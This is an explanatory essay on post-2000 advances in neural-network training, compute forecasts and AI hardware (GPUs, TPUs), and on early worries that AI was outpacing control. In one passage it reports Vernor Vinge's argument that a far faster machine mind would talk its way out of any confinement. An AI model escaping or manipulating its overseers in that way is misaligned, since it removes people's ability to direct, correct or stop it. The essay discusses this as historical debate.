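# Advances in Hardware, Data and Deep Learning After 2000 and the Worry That AI Was Moving Too Fast

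## Background: how neural networks learn and where AI stood in 2000

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things for which people use their intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or playing chess. Between 2000 and 2020, computers became cheaper and more efficient, and the internet and cheap storage made available very large collections of text, images and records, known as big data. Researchers also found better ways to train neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units whose connection strengths the computer learns from examples. Over the same period, a growing number of researchers and members of the public came to fear that AI was advancing faster than people could learn to control it. Whether the technical advances caused this fear depends on very different kinds of evidence, from measurements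 of chips to opinion surveys, and on what people mean when they say AI is moving too fast.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network takes in numbers and gives out numbers. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a network that reads handwritten digits. The network takes in the brightness of every pixel and gives out ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. One or more hidden layers of units sit between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the strength of the connection it came along (the weight), adds up the results, and applies a nonlinear function (a curve) to the total. Without this function, many layers could compute only what a single layer can. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers.

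The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Improving the weights requires a measure of how wrong the answers are. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which popularized the standard training method, squared the difference between each output and the correct one, added up the squares over all outputs and examples, and halved the sum. The computer then calculates the slope of the error for each weight, which is how much the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. It moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. A small number called the learning rate controls the size of the move.

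A simple example is a network with one weight, 0.5, and without the curve. The input is 2, so the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The correct answer is 3, so the error is ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2. The slope of the error is the difference times the input, (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, and the minus sign means that raising the weight will lower the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight changes by −0.1 × (−4) = +0.4 and becomes 0.9. The output is now 1.8 and the error 0.72. A second step raises the weight to 1.14 and lowers the error to about 0.26. With more steps, the weight approaches 1.5, where the output is exactly 3.

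Hidden layers make this harder because nobody has specified what a hidden unit should output. Suppose the 2 in the example came from a hidden unit, which had multiplied an input of 1 by an earlier weight of 2. A small rise in the hidden unit's output raises the final output by half as much, because the weight between them is 0.5. The slope of the error at the hidden unit is then (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1, and multiplying by that unit's own input of 1 gives the slope for the earlier weight, also −1. So the earlier weight should go up too, by 0.1. Backpropagation does this calculation for a whole network, starting with the error at the output and working back layer by layer. At each layer, it reuses the slopes it has just calculated for the layer above.

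Rumelhart and colleagues tried the method on toy problems. One network had to decide whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. It needed 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible rows, or 91,200 presentations, to learn the rule. Another network learned two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, from statements such as who was whose aunt. After training on 100 of the 104 possible statements, it completed the other four correctly, though four is a very small test. The more interesting result was that its hidden units had learned to encode features that the inputs did not give explicitly. One separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family.

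The three researchers acknowledged in the paper that small downhill steps are not guaranteed to reach the best possible set of weights. In practice, their networks seldom got stuck, and only when they had barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections provided a way around the sticking points.

### Three inputs, each limiting the others

Progress with such systems draws on computation, data and methods.

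The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, like the multiplication 0.5 × 2 above. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a system. It grows with the number of weights and the number of examples the computer works through, so doubling both requires about four times the training compute. Training time also depends on the chip. An ordinary processor does its calculations one after another, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), originally built for video games, does many simple calculations at once. Backpropagation splits easily into such calculations, and Rumelhart and colleagues noted in 1986 that parallel hardware would suit their rule for changing the weights.

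Quantities of this sort often grow by a steady percentage, and a convenient measure of such growth is the doubling time, or how long a quantity takes to double. Small differences in doubling time quickly lead to large differences in size. Over ten years, a quantity that doubles every two years (the usual figure for Moore's law, an observation about the number of transistors on a chip) grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold.

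Data means the examples a network learns from. A network with many weights and few examples can fit those examples perfectly, quirks included, and then fail on new ones. In the 2003 paper *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt ranked a training set "as large as possible" above every other practice for reading documents by machine, and they enlarged their own by adding distorted copies of its images. Methods are everything else: the layout of the network, the shape of the curve inside each unit, the starting weights, and the rule for changing them.

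Adding computing power or data helps a neural network little when the other is scarce. Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist then at Bell Labs, built networks in the 1990s that read the handwriting on bank cheques. One that he described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable numbers. The network that revived the field by winning a 2012 image-recognition contest had a fairly similar design, with eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers. Most of the method existed in the 1990s, but researchers could not yet show what it could do. Understanding AI argues that LeCun could not have trained such a large network in the early 1990s because no chip was fast enough. Even a supercomputer would not have solved the problem, it argues, because the training images did not exist in usable form and would have been very expensive to collect.

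Speech recognition researchers had run into the same limits earlier, using statistical models rather than neural networks. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, IBM's researchers had to gather English text wherever they could find it, and were lucky to get 100 million words of legal documents that the company had digitized while defending itself in antitrust cases. By 1984 their system could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe needed a whole night to process each one.

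To tell whether they are making progress, researchers need a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing different systems. Some benchmarks start as training data. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li assembled 9,000 labelled pictures in 101 categories for her doctoral work. Other researchers started training on the same pictures and comparing their results, and the collection became a standard test for computer vision.

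### The field around 2000

By 2000 AI had disappointed its backers twice. Many of its founders in the 1950s had predicted machines as intelligent as people within a generation. In 1974, after criticism from the mathematician James Lighthill and pressure from the US Congress, the American and British governments stopped funding undirected AI research. Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. These were expensive to maintain and made absurd mistakes on unusual inputs, and by the end of 1993 more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after peaking in 1986 and, by the count in Communications of the ACM, did not reach its low until around 1999.

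Researchers and companies responded in part by dropping the name "AI". Companies sold rule-based programs as "business logic". Academics called their work informatics, knowledge-based systems or computational intelligence, sometimes because they considered it a different subject and sometimes because the new names helped with funding. Attendance at AI conferences is therefore a poor guide to what machines could do. IBM's speech group did not regard its work as AI, and by the end of the 1990s people were dictating to home computers using software descended from that line of research. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

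AI's poor reputation outlasted the slump. In October 2005 John Markoff of the *New York Times* reported that five robot vehicles had just completed a 132-mile desert course, but still described AI as a technology that for decades had "overpromised and underdelivered". BillK (2005) copied the article to an internet mailing list in *Any progress towards AI at all?*

Neural networks had two setbacks of their own. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a network with a single layer of weights could recognise, and by the 1980s the subject had vanished from AI textbooks. Backpropagation, which several people had invented independently in the 1970s and 1980s, revived interest in neural networks, but that interest later faded. Cook (2016), in *The big deal about neural networks*, quotes statisticians who date this second decline to the mid-1990s and the recovery to after 2010.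 The support vector machine, which learns only one layer of weights on top of fixed features, displaced neural networks. It needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory behind it.

By 2000, neural networks were probably marginal in research but useful in a few trades. Skynet Today's *A Brief History of Neural Nets and Deep Learning* repeats the recollections of LeCun and of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the 1986 authors and later a professor at the University of Toronto, that journals and conferences routinely rejected papers on the subject. One referee reportedly turned a paper down simply because it was about neural networks. Both men were later proved right, and people in that position tend to remember the opposition vividly. Other evidence suggests that neural networks were less neglected. Manchester University taught them in an ordinary second-year course in the mid-1990s,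 the leading textbook of 1995 gave them one chapter of 27, and at one point LeCun's system was reading more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. Still, it seems clear that few specialists in 2000 expected the next great advance to come from neural networks.

### Hinton's diagnosis

In his 2015 lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton argued that everyone had drawn the wrong conclusion from the failure of backpropagation. He attributed its problems in 1986 to labelled datasets that were thousands of times too small and computers that were millions of times too slow. He added that researchers had set the starting weights "in a stupid way" and used the wrong curve to compute each unit's output.

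Starting weights matter because each step back through a layer multiplies the slope by the weight on the connection, which was 0.5 in the example above. Ten such steps shrink the slope to about a thousandth of its original size, so the earliest layers hardly learn.

The large numbers are rough. In an earlier course lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton (2012) said the method had failed in the 1990s because computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small. The two figures for computers differ by a factor of about a thousand. The later date accounts for some of that difference, but doubling every two years for twelve years gives a factor of only 64. The figures are best read as the sense of scale of one participant, who had backed neural networks throughout and had an interest in showing that the idea had been sound. Two of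 the four points are also about methods. The diagnosis does not show how much each shortage mattered, and only experiments that change one input while holding the others constant could determine that.

In his 2012 lecture, Hinton also described a bet from 1995. Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big neural networks worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both lost. Neither bet concerned the size of computers or datasets, which Hinton considered the real obstacle. If he was right, a method could look like a failure for twenty years and then start working with fairly modest changes, because chips had become more powerful and datasets larger. Even specialists have trouble predicting that kind of progress.

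### Three claims about pace

People who say AI is moving too fast may mean that it is advancing quickly, that its advance is speeding up, or that it is advancing faster than the means of controlling it. People often conflate these three claims, but each requires different evidence.

Any claim that AI was moving quickly needs a comparison, whether with earlier decades, with other technologies or with what researchers had expected. Benchmark results over several years and forecasts recorded in advance are direct evidence. Measurements of chips, datasets and training compute are less direct, because they track AI's inputs rather than its results. The two can diverge for a long time. Markoff's 2005 article observed that until recently progress in AI had lagged far behind progress in computing.

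Showing that progress is speeding up requires a series of measurements long enough to reveal a change in the rate itself. A quantity that doubles steadily, going 1, 2, 4, 8, grows by a larger amount each time, which looks like acceleration even though the doubling time is constant. Whether this counts as speeding up depends on whether one measures growth in absolute or percentage terms, and people who disagree about acceleration sometimes disagree only about this. Benchmark scores are also awkward evidence because they cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains must shrink near the top regardless of how the underlying ability changes.

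The claim about control compares how fast AI is advancing with how fast methods of controlling it are improving, and these two rates have no common unit. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Relevant evidence includes reports of systems that behaved in ways their makers had not intended, experiments on methods for correcting such behaviour, and counts of the people and money devoted to each side, but none of these measures the gap. The claim also does not follow from the other two, because even slow progress in AI would outpace control if nobody worked on control, while control would keep up with fast progress if its methods improved equally fast.

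Surveys and written warnings record what people believed about the pace of AI, and when. They are good evidence that people were worried, but much weaker evidence that the worry was justified. They can also help show whether the technical advances caused the worry. If so, it should have grown after the advances, mainly among people who had heard of them, and those people should have given the advances as their reason. Fears from before 2000 must have had some other source.

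## Forecasts based on the growth of computing power

Before neural networks worked well, a few researchers forecast when human-level AI would arrive without knowing how it would work. They estimated the computing power of the human brain, looked at how quickly computers were getting cheaper, and calculated when an affordable computer would match it. Some of the best-known warnings around 2000 were based on these calculations, at a time when AI still had a poor reputation.

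### From the retina to a date

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which biologists understand unusually well and which does a similar job to robot vision programs. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec multiplied this by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina.

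Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, the chess computer. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because no independent evidence sets the fraction at a thirtieth, and a hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

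Moravec estimated that individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS of computing power in 1998, which left a 200,000-fold gap. A 100,000-fold gap, which makes the arithmetic simpler, would take about 16.6 doublings to close, or 25 years if computing power doubles every 18 months. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing power, that adds 3.3 doublings, or five years.

| Doubling time | Years to close a gap of 100,000 times | Date, counting from 1998 | Delay if the brain needs ten times more |
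|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16.6 | 2015 | 3.3 years |
| 18 months | 24.9 | 2023 | 5.0 years |
| 24 months | 33.2 | 2031 | 6.6 years |

A tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power affects the forecast less than the difference between doubling every 18 months and every 24. Moravec reported that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain in the 2020s, which left some margin for error.

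The price of the machine matters even more. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his forecasts changed. In the 1970s he put the brain at a trillion operations a second (10¹²) and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build such a computer in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. His essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from the same decade, also gave ten years. By the late 1990s his estimate had risen to 100 trillion (10¹⁴) and his date had moved to the 2020s or about 2030. At 18 months per doubling, the hundredfold rise explains only ten years of the delay. Most of the rest came from the change in budget. Nobody had paid for an Apollo-scale project, so he was now waiting for a $1,000 machine, and a millionfold fall in price takes about 30 years.

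### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil arrived at similar dates with a much more ambitious theory. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treated Moore's law as one case of a pattern that also covered all technology and biological evolution. He argued that each stage provides better tools for the next, so progress speeds up. When one method runs out, as he expected the shrinking of transistors to do by 2019, another takes over. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had fallen from three years before 1950 to two years by the 1960s and one year by 2001.

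In his mathematical model, the computing power that a dollar buys is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Both therefore grow by a steady percentage, like money earning compound interest. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the percentage rises. However, the model assumes that a unit of computation always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, growth would be slower.

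Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, yet he too expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in the 2020s, giving 2023 in one passage and "around 2020" in another. The higher estimate made little difference to the date because he expected growth in computing power to keep accelerating. On the curve he fitted to the historical data, a tenfold increase in the brain estimate moves the date only from about 2024 to about 2027.

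Kurzweil (2000) also made exponential growth vivid. *The age of spiritual machines*, first published in 1999, retells the story of an inventor who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, and so on. The emperor gets into trouble in the second half of the board. Computing power had doubled about 32 times since the 1940s, so it had just finished the first half.

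In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil gave two later dates, 2029 for a computer that could pass for human in conversation and 2045 for the Singularity, a transformation so fast that unaided humans could not follow it. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation behind the 2045 date. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy about as much computing power as all human brains combined, and the world would spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computers, which is a billion times $1,000. Each year's new computers would then have a billion times the power of all human brains. The choice of a billion seems arbitrary, because by the same reasoning one year's new computers would already equal all human brains in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts found it unclear why that would not be disruptive enough.

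*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as treating his law as proof that the Singularity was inevitable. Fitted curves fall far short of proving this, especially if they were chosen selectively. A LessWrong post, *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, suggests that he may have cherry-picked his examples, since many technologies have not followed the law.

### The intelligence explosion

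A computer as powerful as a brain is not necessarily more dangerous than a person. The forecast dates were alarming because of an older argument about what would happen after computers became that powerful.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Irving John Good (1964) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He also thought that going from a human-level machine to an ultraintelligent one would be cheap, perhaps only doubling the cost. Good (1962) had already suggested that a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would need only a little more money to reach that of "the baby Newton".

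I. J. Good considered an intelligence explosion unquestionable, but his argument leaves out how difficult each improvement is. If the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and every later machine works twice as fast as the one before, the design times are two years, one year, six months and so on, and even an endless series adds up to only four years. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, every generation takes two years and there is no explosion. The growth of computing power does not settle which case is closer to the truth.

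Good was hopeful and believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He mentioned control only as a proviso, writing that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought the proviso would fail. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out of any confinement. He also argued that banning such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first, because the competitive advantage was too great.

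Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement in computer hardware. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The reason to fear it was the prospect of an intelligence explosion, though a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was later sceptical of such an explosion.

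### Bill Joy's warning

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the forecasts to a much wider audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to the day he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. He had expected Moore's law to last only until about 2010. In 1999, news of progress in molecular electronics, which builds circuits from individual molecules, convinced him that it could continue for another 30 years. Doubling every 18 months for 30 years gives 20 doublings, or a factor of about a million, so Joy expected the computers of 2030 to be that much more powerful than those of 2000, enough "to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec".

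Besides AI, he worried about robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines. All of these could copy themselves, he argued, so a single accident or attack could spread out of control. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but these technologies might require only knowledge. He proposed relinquishment, which meant no longer pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge, and cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

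Joy's essay is useful evidence about what caused the worry, because he gave both dates and reasons. Progress in chips and molecular electronics alarmed him, and Kurzweil's extrapolation turned that alarm into a fear about intelligent machines. He did not cite AI's achievements as a reason. He wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine in his own work, and that the prospect had seemed very distant because computers could not think.

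Other people were much calmer about the same forecasts. Kurzweil defended Joy against critics who thought the dangers were a century away, but rejected relinquishment. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid answered Joy by recalling the 1950s, when futurists promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse.

### How sound are the brain estimates?

Moravec's estimate depended heavily on how he scaled up the retina. Scaling by the number of neurons gave 10 trillion operations a second, and scaling by volume gave 100 trillion. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, which could leave computers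 short by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings, or 50 years at 18 months each, so a large enough error about the brain could change the forecast dates.

Later estimates were closer to the middle of the range. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared several estimates and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy and considered four methods of estimation. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would be enough. This figure falls between Moravec's and Kurzweil's, although instructions, calculations and FLOP are not quite the same unit.

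A more basic problem is that Moravec's hardware estimate depends on somebody writing or training very efficient programs. His figure allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions a second, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate one. He was assuming that the programs would instead imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. The estimate also covers only running the programs. Moravec expected training to happen on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots.

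Moravec pointed out that engineers had predicted the end of hardware improvement before. In the mid-1970s they warned that chip features three micrometres wide were close to the limit, but progress then sped up. That is a good reason to distrust such warnings, but it does not guarantee a replacement for every method that reaches its limit. Vinge wrote that the trend could fail if chips became too complicated for engineers to automate their design. The premise that hardware will keep improving can be tested directly against measured chip trends.

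### The hardware hypothesis

The hardest premise to defend is that the software will follow once computers are powerful enough. Moravec (1998) stated it in *Power and Presence*, where he argued that how soon intelligent machines arrive depends on how fast computers improve. The computer scientist Bart Selman still appealed to this hardware hypothesis in 2015. It is testable because it implies that AI should stall when researchers' own computers stop improving, even if computers elsewhere get faster.

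Moravec believed that this had already happened. From 1960 to 1990 computers became 100,000 times as powerful, but AI programs went on running at about 1 MIPS. Budgets had shrunk, more research groups were sharing the money, and researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. When the computing power available to AI programs began to double every year after 1990, they started to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines to it for the publicity, and chess programs improved from dreadful in the 1950s to world champion in 1997.

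John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, explained the slow progress very differently. Moravec recalls McCarthy saying that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec's history does not refute this, because methods changed along with the machines after 1990, as programs began to learn more from examples. Moravec also credited the progress in chess partly to a handful of good ideas.

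The best reply is that researchers find good ideas by trying many bad ones, and a slow computer limits how many they can try. Some of the vision programs Moravec mentions took about an hour at 10 MIPS to find objects in a cluttered scene. At 10,000 MIPS the same job would take less than four seconds. Hinton blamed backpropagation's earlier failures on slow computers, but also on data and methods, so his diagnosis supports only a weaker version of the hypothesis, that computing power is one of several bottlenecks. A cleaner test would be to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones.

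Kurzweil accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) he said the controversy had moved on to algorithms. He proposed copying the brain, because the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he expected people to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. AI Impacts objected that he never worked out how many years the software would take or compared its progress with the hardware's. Vinge was more cautious and thought that intelligent software might arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

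### The forecasts as they look in 2026

Moravec was right that computing power would matter a great deal, and that programs would get most of their content by learning from examples on large central computers. He was wrong about who would pay for that power. He doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people were so plentiful, so he expected this to wait until such a machine was cheap. Companies have since built giant data centres for AI. Kurzweil expected the software to come from brain scans, which also looks wrong so far, since the network that revived the field in 2012 learned from labelled pictures.

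The most careful successor to these forecasts was Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, from the early 2020s, which used comparisons with biology to estimate the computation needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. The writer Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom but considers the report's central date, in the 2050s, no longer plausible. Most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander as saying that Cotra was close on spending and on computation per dollar, but expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year when the real figure was 200 per cent. Over ten years, the first rate makes the same amount of computation about 14 times as effective, and the second about 59,000 times. The difference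 equals about 18 years of progress in chips whose performance doubles every 18 months. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is harsher, arguing that the hard part of the forecast is estimating the computation AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong.

Extrapolation can show when a certain amount of computing power will become affordable if a trend continues, but not whether that amount is enough or whether people could control the result. Kurzweil's 2029 and the end of Vinge's window, 2030, now look more plausible than Cotra's 2050s, but this is weak support for Kurzweil's and Vinge's reasoning. Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of 200, yet both chose the same decade, so such a forecast can be close to the right date because its errors cancel out.

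## Measurements of computing hardware

Moravec, Kurzweil and Joy assumed in their forecasts that computing power would keep doubling every 12 to 18 months. After 2000, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at close to its old pace, but the speed of a single processor almost stopped rising. Hardware for neural networks still got much faster, because their arithmetic runs well on chips that do many calculations at once.

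### Transistors, cost and energy

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip company Fairchild, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, a doubling every 2.05 years. The A100, a GPU that Nvidia released in 2020, has 54 billion, a doubling every 1.9 years since the Pentium 4. Some of that growth came from making the chip nearly four times as large. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 2.4 years.

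The economist William Nordhaus measured the cost of calculation, which transistor counts do not show. He started with clerks who calculated by hand in the nineteenth century and found that costs began to fall much faster around the Second World War. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, lists a 2001 version of his study in which the instructions per second that a dollar buys doubled every 1.6 years.

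Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, and his colleagues measured how many computations computers could perform per kilowatt-hour. The number doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, but Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. At the slower rate, efficiency improves 14-fold in ten years, compared with 83-fold at the earlier rate.

### The end of Dennard scaling

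Heat caused the slowdown. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how shrinking a transistor and lowering its voltage in the same proportion affects its speed and power use. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage times the number of switches per second. If all lengths and the voltage shrink by a factor of 1.4, the capacitance falls by 1.4 and the square of the voltage by about 2, while the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Each transistor then uses half as much power, and twice as many fit into the same area, so a chip of the same size can run 1.4 times as fast without giving off more heat.

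By the mid-2000s engineers could not lower the voltage much further, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. At a fixed voltage, a smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the one it replaces, so fitting twice as many on a chip doubles the heat. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors, called cores, on one chip. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) described this change while it was happening. The researchers' desktop processor had two cores running at 3.16 billion cycles a second. An Intel server processor that Google was using in 2015 had 18 cores running at 2.3 billion cycles a second.

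Parallel chips can do more work with the same power because a core's power use rises faster than its speed. A core that runs 20 per cent slower typically needs about 20 per cent less voltage, so its power falls to 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.51 of what it was. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and do 1.6 times as much work, if the work can be divided between them. GPUs take this much further. Raina and colleagues explain that GPUs devote far more of their transistors to arithmetic than an ordinary processor does, and fewer to control and to caches, the small stores that keep recently used data nearby.

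### Why neural networks suit a GPU

Many programs are hard to divide among cores because each step depends on the result of the one before, but neural networks are much easier to divide. For example, a layer might have two units, A with weights 2 and 0.5, and B with weights −1 and 1. If the inputs are 1 and 2, A's total is 1 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 and B's is 1 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 1. For a second example with inputs 3 and 1, the totals are 6.5 and −2. This calculation is a matrix multiplication of a grid of inputs and a grid of weights. None of the four totals depends on any other, so four cores can calculate them at the same time.

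Backpropagation mostly uses the same operation, since it multiplies each layer's slopes by the layer's weights and by its inputs. It has to process the layers in order, but it can do the calculations within a layer at the same time.

The largest network of this simple kind that Raina and colleagues timed had 4,096 inputs feeding 11,008 units, and the computer processed 192 examples together. One pass from inputs to units therefore produces 11,008 × 192, or about 2.1 million, separate totals. Each total takes 4,096 multiplications, so the whole pass takes about 8.7 billion, enough to keep a few hundred cores busy. Processing examples together also lets the chip fetch a weight from memory once and use it many times.

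Moving numbers can take longer than calculating with them. On the researchers' graphics card, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and transfers between the card and the computer's main memory took up most of that time. The researchers solved the problem by keeping all the weights on the card throughout training and sending the examples in large blocks.

### CUDA and the 2009 comparison

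Until the mid-2000s, anyone who wanted to use a GPU for anything besides graphics had to write the calculation as if it were graphics. In 2006, Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard used GPUs to run neural networks that read documents, but it took a lot of effort. Nvidia announced CUDA in late 2006 and released it in 2007. This programming platform lets people write short general-purpose programs and run them on many of a GPU's cores at once. According to Understanding AI, Nvidia hoped to attract scientists with jobs such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not specifically thinking of neural networks. Few people wanted CUDA at first, and downloads fell for three years after peaking in 2009.

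Raina and colleagues used CUDA to train deep belief networks, whose layers learn one after another to model unlabelled data. The training rule differs from backpropagation but relies on the same matrix multiplications. They timed a computer with a two-core processor, first without and then with an Nvidia GTX 280 card, which had 240 cores. The processor used the faster of two highly optimised mathematics libraries, and the GPU's time included data transfers. Each run processed a million small patches cut from photographs.

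| Number of weights | Two-core processor | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

Raina and colleagues attributed the larger speed-ups to big matrices keeping more of the GPU busy. Their figures suggest that the CPU slowing down disproportionately on larger networks contributed more. From the second network to the third, the number of weights rose about ninefold and the GPU's time rose 7.5-fold, but the CPU's time rose 31-fold. The GPU was only about ten times as fast as the CPU on networks made of many small matrices, and 5 to 15 times as fast on sparse coding, a different learning method.

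Even a tenfold speedup let researchers try much larger networks. The three researchers surveyed published deep belief networks and found that they had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. With a GPU, they could train one with about 100 million weights in around a day, while a CPU would have needed several weeks. The experiment measured only training time, so it did not show whether the larger networks would recognise anything better.

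### Google's first TPU

A GPU is still a fairly general chip. In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres' capacity to run the neural networks involved. They designed, built and installed a specialised chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months. It handled only inference, which means running networks that are already trained. Google bought ordinary GPUs for training.

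The TPU's main component is a grid of 256 × 256 = 65,536 small circuits, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The grid runs at 700 million cycles a second, which comes to 92 trillion operations a second, counting each multiplication and addition separately. The weights stay in place while the inputs pass from one circuit to the next, so the chip seldom has to read its large on-chip memory, which takes much more power than the arithmetic.

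Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU, both in use in the same Google data centres. They used six networks from Google's services, representing 95 per cent of its inference work. Weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the Intel chip and 15 times as fast as the GPU. The gains varied widely, from 71 times the Intel chip's speed on one network to 1.2 times on another, where the TPU only matched the GPU.

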